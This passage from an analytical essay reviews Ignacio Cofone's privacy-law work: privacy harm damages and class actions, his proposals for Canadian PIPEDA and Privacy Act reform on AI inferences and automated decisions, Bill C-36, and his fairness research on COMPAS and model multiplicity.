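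Recent case law has also moved against him. In 2023 he cited the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, as one that had resisted the Supreme Court's limits. But in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held in *Popa v. Microsoft* that plaintiffs must show that the particular information collected caused a harm similar to the highly offensive intrusions of traditional tort law. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that advises defendants, reports that a court has since relied on *Popa* to deny class certification in *Lewis v. Magnite*. If judges must examine what each person revealed, a shared data practice is no longer enough to certify a class.

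### Putting a price on the harm

Reviewers have mostly welcomed the book, and the Canadian Studies Network gave it a best book award in 2025. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, raised the hardest practical question, which is how courts should value the harm and divide the money. He reviewed the book and took part in a symposium on the law blog Balkinization (2024).

Pasquale's benchmark is a case against the American insurer Aetna, which sent letters to about 12,000 people in envelopes whose clear windows let others see that they had taken HIV drugs. Aetna settled for $17 million, or roughly $1,400 per person. Each person was to receive $500, and those with further financial or emotional losses could seek up to $20,000. Some letters may have revealed the secret to a family member, and others only to a postal worker. Pasquale thought $500 could deter misconduct even where the recipient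 suffered nothing, but that $20,000 was too little for the worst cases. He wanted a fuller account of when everyone should receive the same amount and when the worst affected should receive more.

Cofone's class action essay offers a procedure for this. A court could create subclasses for people with different later losses, or compensate everyone for the shared harm and let individuals claim the rest separately. The structure is realistic, since the Aetna settlement worked much like this, but it does not determine the amounts of compensation.

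He took up that problem in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2* (2025). Courts could treat privacy harm as an injury to dignity, or as the distress that a reasonable person would feel, and base damages on the sums they award in similar cases. He notes that the European Court of Human Rights awarded damages for nonmaterial harm in about two-thirds of the cases where it found a privacy violation, with an average award of €16,000. Common law courts have awarded as much as $100,000 for emotional distress.

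These figures come from cases against governments or over individual distress, and they are too large to award to millions of people. At €16,000 each, the 7 million 23andMe customers would be owed about €112 billion. Even $100 each for the US customers would come to $640 million, more than twice the $300 million the company got for its assets. Cofone also suggests low statutory caps on intangible damages. These are more workable, but an amount that a legislature sets to keep lawsuits manageable is closer to a standard charge than a measure of anyone's injury.

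His other answer is to combine lawsuits with public enforcement, because a regulator can impose a fine without calculating what each victim lost. Pasquale had asked how courts and regulators should divide this work. In *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1* (2025), Cofone suggested that regulators pursue systemic practices while courts compensate individuals. He also agreed with another participant, Elettra Bietti, that lawsuits after the event can miss gradual harms, such as when a hiring algorithm slowly narrows one group's opportunities. He would add audits before deployment and bans on some high-risk practices.

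### Litigation costs and consent

Business groups worry that lawyers will look for trivial violations and use the cost of a trial to force settlements. In a 2019 report that Cofone quotes, Alan McQuinn and Daniel Castro argued that money spent on legal risk cannot go into lower prices or new products. Cofone accepts that class actions can encourage weak claims. Besides caps, he suggests that plaintiffs pay the defendant's legal fees when a claim is frivolous and have their own fees paid when it has merit.

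On the podcast, he added that the present system is expensive too, because a company may need a data protection officer and impact assessments whether its practices are safe or dangerous. Liability would cost careful companies less and exploitative ones more. This is a good argument about incentives, but it depends on companies being able to predict what a court will call exploitation. A small company that cannot predict this may buy insurance or avoid offering a useful service, even if it is careful.

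On consent, Nikolas Guggenberger argued in the symposium that people differ in what they want to share, so judging a privacy violation requires an inquiry into individual preferences, which makes tort law a difficult fit. Cofone replied that courts should apply an objective standard. He also denied that he considers consent unimportant, arguing that clicking "I agree" on thousands of online terms does not amount to consent.

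That answer works well for a user who clicks without reading, but it is less complete for a patient who discusses the risks with a doctor and then chooses to share their genome with a company. If real consent still matters, a court would have to ask what the patient understood and wanted, which brings back some of the individual inquiry that Cofone hopes to avoid. The patient's consent also could not settle whether the company had wronged a sister who was never consulted.

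## Legal duties for AI inferences: advice to Canada and research at Oxford

A statute can limit what a company predicts about a sister whom nobody consulted, whereas a better consent form would not help her. Cofone urged Canada to pass such a law three years before *The Privacy Fallacy* appeared. He first proposed rights over the inferences that companies draw, and later proposed requiring government departments to test systems that draw inferences.

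### The 2020 report on PIPEDA

In January 2020, Canada's Privacy Commissioner opened a consultation on how to adapt PIPEDA, the country's private-sector privacy law, to AI. The office received 86 submissions and commissioned a report from Cofone, then an assistant professor at McGill.

In *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report*, Cofone (2020) recommended that the statute define personal information to include inferences, so that people could correct a prediction about themselves or object to its use. The Commissioner already treated credit scores as personal information, so the change would partly confirm existing practice. However, it can be unclear what correcting a prediction would involve. A shop can replace a wrong postcode, but its estimate that a healthy customer has a 30% chance of diabetes may have been sound on the evidence.

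The report also proposed a right to an explanation of automated decisions and a right to have a human reconsider them. European law's main protection covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies an incentive to add an employee who approves every result. The rights Cofone proposed would apply whenever automation played a part in the decision.

Companies often object that they cannot explain a complex model, or that doing so would reveal trade secrets. Cofone pointed out that a company can always give some explanation, because it can at least present the input data, the training data and the model. But someone refused a loan would learn little from a file of model parameters. His better answer is to explain the individual decision, which can show the applicant what counted against them without exposing how the whole system works.

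In other respects the report was generous to AI developers. Under its proposal, companies could use de-identified data (records stripped of names and other identifying details) without consent for research or statistics, including to train commercial AI. So a shop could train the diabetes model described earlier without asking its customers, but its prediction about a particular customer would still be personal information. The strictest duties would therefore apply close to where the harm arises. The report also kept consent as the main basis for using data, a much milder position than in *The Privacy Fallacy*.

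Under PIPEDA, the Commissioner could investigate companies and recommend changes to their practices, but could not order those changes or impose fines. Cofone proposed binding orders and penalties of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

He also proposed a private right of action, which would let people sue for damages of $100 to $10,000 per breach without waiting for an investigation. In a class action, one breach affecting 100,000 people would cost a company at least $10 million, the same as the fixed maximum fine. To limit the cost to business, he suggested giving companies thirty days to fix a violation before anyone could sue.

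### What the Commissioner adopted

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published its final recommendations, *A Regulatory Framework for AI* (2020), the same month. It accepted that personal information should include inferences, and it called for both rights over automated decisions, without the word "solely". It also called for binding orders and financial penalties. For defining a "meaningful explanation", it recommended language similar to Cofone's.

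The two documents differed most over when companies could use data without consent. Cofone wanted an exception limited to de-identified data and to uses that serve the public good, not merely commercial profit. The Commissioner preferred a broader exception for "legitimate commercial interests", with de-identification where possible. Companies would first have to assess the privacy risks and weigh their interests against people's rights.

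The Commissioner's document gave no penalty amounts and did not mention a private right of action. The omission does not necessarily mean that the office had rejected one, since according to Cofone its annual reports from 2016–17 to 2018–19 supported lawsuits by individuals.

### Three federal bills

Parliament has not yet enacted any of this. Bill C-11, which the government introduced in 2020, provided for orders, penalties and a right to explanation, but it would have let people sue only after the Commissioner had investigated. In *Public consultation on the Privacy Act*, a submission to the Department of Justice, Cofone, Qarri and Wiener (2021) argued that this condition would leave people without redress for smaller violations that the Commissioner might not pursue. They asked for a direct right to sue government agencies too.

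Bill C-11 died when Parliament dissolved, according to *Implications of Canada's proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations*, by the law firm MLT Aikins. Its successor, Bill C-27 of 2022, combined privacy reform with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. According to another firm, WeirFoulds, that act would have required risk assessments and measures against bias for high-impact AI systems. Bill C-27 lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and any unfinished bills.

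On 15 June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-36, which the law firm Miller Thomson counts as the third major attempt to reform PIPEDA. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, ordinary penalties would reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and penalties for certain offences would reach $25 million or 5%. A company with global revenue of $2 billion could be fined up to $60 million under the ordinary rule, compared with $40 million under Cofone's 2020 proposal. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would take over private-sector enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner, whose office commissioned Cofone's report.

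The Parliament of Canada's official record, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), showed no second-reading debate on the bill by late August. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, reported on 19 September that the autumn session would decide its fate. Even a quick vote might change little at first. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) reviewed the steps that must follow before the law takes effect and expects no substantive reform until 2030 or later.

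Cofone's own objection, published in the Canadian policy magazine Policy Options (2026), is that the bill requires companies to disclose automated decisions but does not limit what the systems may decide. For example, a bank would have to tell a customer that software had decided on their loan, and the customer could ask which data it had used. The bank could still refuse the loan for the same reasons.

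He made a similar point about surveillance pricing, in which a company charges a person more once it works out how much they will pay. The bill gives the new regulator power over the practice. But the estimate can come from patterns in other people's purchases, so Cofone argued that a rule built around a customer's own personal information would not cover it. His 2020 report offers a solution, which is for the law to count inferences as personal information. The estimate would then be the customer's information, whatever data it came from, and a rule on personal information could cover it if the rule limited how companies use such estimates.

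The article also criticized Canada's national AI strategy, which aims for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034. The strategy offers a voluntary "Trusted AI" certificate and funds an AI Safety Institute that cannot stop a company from deploying a system. In Cofone's view, such measures make people feel safe enough to use AI without protecting them. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) criticized the bill for another reason, saying that many of its supposed benefits, including the right of deletion and a ban on some surveillance pricing, merely restate existing law.

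### The 2026 white paper on the Privacy Act

In 2026 the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, also reviewed the Privacy Act, which covers government institutions. In *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI*, Cofone (2026) responded to eleven of the review's twenty-three proposals. He supported all eleven but wanted each to go further.

The review proposed treating the inference of personal data as a form of collection. Cofone agreed and asked Parliament to apply the same necessity test to both. Otherwise, a department could collect only the data it needs to run a programme, then use it to predict who will commit fraud or flee an immigration hearing. He would also give the strongest safeguards to data from which a system is likely to infer something sensitive, such as location records that reveal a person's religion. This reverses the idea in his thesis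 that derived data should get less protection.

#### When a department must assess a system

A privacy impact assessment is a written study of a programme's risks to personal information. Government policy already requires these assessments, but the Commissioner cannot force a department to fix the problems they reveal. The Treasury Board proposed requiring the assessments by law whenever a programme "uses personal data to make a decision about someone".

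Cofone considers that trigger too narrow. A facial recognition system at an airport analyses every passing face but leads to a decision about a traveller only when it finds a match. Predictive policing software may send more patrols to a neighbourhood without deciding anything about a particular resident. He would therefore require an assessment for any AI system that processes personal information at scale or could have uneven effects across a population. The assessment would have to check whether the system makes more errors for some demographic groups than others, and whether outside suppliers obtained their data lawfully.

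His main example, Australia's Robodebt scheme, supports the trigger less well than the airport and policing examples. The scheme matched tax and welfare records and sent incorrect debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people. Cofone argues that it would have fallen outside the Treasury Board's test because it made no decision about a person at any single moment. But a notice demanding money from a named person looks very much like a decision about that person. His trigger also needs a threshold, because otherwise it would cover a department's email filter, which also processes personal information at scale.

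#### A benefit application, step by step

Cofone uses a benefits model to explain why the duties should begin before the final decision. The model gives each application a risk score, and a caseworker then reviews the recommendation and almost always accepts it. Although the caseworker formally makes the decision, in practice the score has determined most outcomes before the review.

| Stage | What happens | What Cofone would require |
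|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The department builds or buys the model | An impact assessment, with error rates for each group |
| Application | A person applies for the benefit | Notice of the automated system before it processes their data |
| Scoring | The model produces a risk score | A right to an explanation of the score |
| Decision | The caseworker accepts the recommendation | The same duties, despite the human approval |
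| Review | The applicant challenges a refusal | A check of both the data and the fairness of the system |

Suppose the model raised an applicant's score because she had moved house three times in a year. From an explanation of the caseworker's decision, she might learn only that her application was high risk, whereas with an explanation of the score she would learn that the moves had counted against her and could reply that she had been fleeing a violent partner. If reviewers found the same error in many applications from one protected group, they would have to refer it to the department's privacy officer for a wider investigation.

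The Treasury Board's proposal already covers systems that "make or support" decisions, so it may cover this model without amendment. Cofone's wording would remove the doubt by including any inference that materially influences an important decision. He relies on the European Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment about a German credit agency. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in what a lender does. Cofone is asking Canada to go further than the court did, since material influence is a lower threshold than a determining role.

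#### Duplication and cost

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal policy with similar aims, covers about 97 institutions, while the Privacy Act covers more than 250. Cofone cites this difference in response to the possible objection that departments already follow the directive. The directive also gives individuals no rights of their own. This is a convincing case for a statute, though the 97 institutions could end up doing similar paperwork twice unless the government merges the two processes.

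He points out that an assessment costs very little compared with the Robodebt settlement of about A$1.8 billion. One disaster does not show that every assessment is worth its price. An assessment that cost A$200,000 would pay for itself if it had a one in 9,000 chance of preventing such a loss, but for a small programme that could lose at most A$1 million, the chance would have to be one in five. The comparison supports thorough assessments of large or dangerous systems and much shorter ones elsewhere.

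An assessment also helps only if someone acts on it. The Australian Royal Commission found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that Robodebt's method was unlawful without new legislation, but the scheme went ahead. This weakens Cofone's claim that nobody caught the errors because no rule required a check at the design stage, but strengthens his case for enforcement.

#### Orders, fines and lawsuits against the state

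The Treasury Board proposed that institutions found in breach should publish a corrective action plan, and that the Federal Court could intervene if they failed to comply. Cofone considers this too slow for a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour. In urgent or systemic cases, he would let the Commissioner directly order a department to change, suspend or abandon a system. Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta already give their commissioners binding powers.

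The Commissioner's recommendations can leave a legal dispute unresolved. For example, the Commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police should have checked whether Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had gathered its images lawfully. The police accepted the recommendations but continued to dispute that they had broken the law.

Cofone also wants fines for government institutions, arguing that a bad reputation harms a department less than it harms a company. But taxpayers fund the department, and a fine may leave it with less money for the people it has harmed. Partly for this reason, Britain's data protection regulator has largely preferred reprimands to fines for public bodies since 2022. Ordering a department to suspend a faulty system avoids this problem.

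He adds that the Supreme Court has called the Privacy Act "quasi-constitutional", so it cannot protect people less than a commercial statute does. This overstates the law, because the label guides how courts interpret the act and does not oblige Parliament to include fines. But it is a strong political argument, especially if Bill C-36 brings large penalties for companies.

The white paper takes a more flexible position on lawsuits than the 2021 submission. Cofone now accepts, as a minimum, a right to compensation after the Commissioner makes a finding. He would reserve direct access to the courts for AI decisions that affect constitutional interests such as equality and liberty, and allow class actions when a system harms many people in a similar way.

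### What counts as an accurate prediction

Testing a system for errors requires a reliable record of what happened. Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai examined this problem in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2025), using data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The data became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people.

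Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used causal inference, which tries to separate the effect of race from other factors, and found that predictive models can worsen the racial bias already in the data. They also found that, contrary to what many critics of fairness rules assume, fairness constraints do not necessarily make these models less accurate. Part of their explanation is that the data record rearrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime.

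For example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 300 in each reoffend. Police arrest 180 of the reoffenders in the first group but 120 in the second, because they patrol the first group's neighbourhood more. A model trained on arrests will put the risk at 18% in the first group and 12% in the second, although the true rate is 30% in both. A rule that equalises the two predictions makes the model worse at predicting arrests but may make it better at comparing the groups' true risk.

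Researchers cannot observe the true rate, so they have to assume how far arrests distort it, and the distortion may be smaller for serious violence than for drug possession. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues had used the same Florida data in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017) and found a conflict between common fairness constraints and public safety, measured by rearrests for violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai give a good reason to distrust the usual baseline, but they do not show that fairness never involves a trade-off. The white paper's tests for unequal errors have the same measurement problem, because a benefits agency finds fraud mainly among the people it chooses to investigate.

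Even when records are reliable, equally accurate models can disagree about a person. Prakhar Ganesh, Cofone and colleagues studied this problem, called model multiplicity, in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024). Two models that each classify 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly could disagree about as many as 200 of them. An applicant might then be turned down for a job because a developer happened to choose one model over the other. The paper combines experiments with an analysis of Canadian anti-discrimination law and finds a gap between that law and the harm an arbitrary choice can do.

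*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, which Cofone also co-wrote, concerns the data that developers use to build such models. Synthetic data are records that a computer generates, sometimes from real people's records and sometimes from a simulation. The paper classifies these data conceptually and does not test a system. It argues that the law should consider how synthetic data depend on collected data. A synthetic hospital record that closely follows a real patient's may expose information about that patient, while one from a general simulation of an illness carries much less risk.

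Cofone's book in progress, *Plausible*, is about how the law should govern people's reliance on AI systems. This reliance can weaken legal safeguards. For example, a duty to have a human review each decision does little to protect applicants if the caseworker almost always accepts the model's score.
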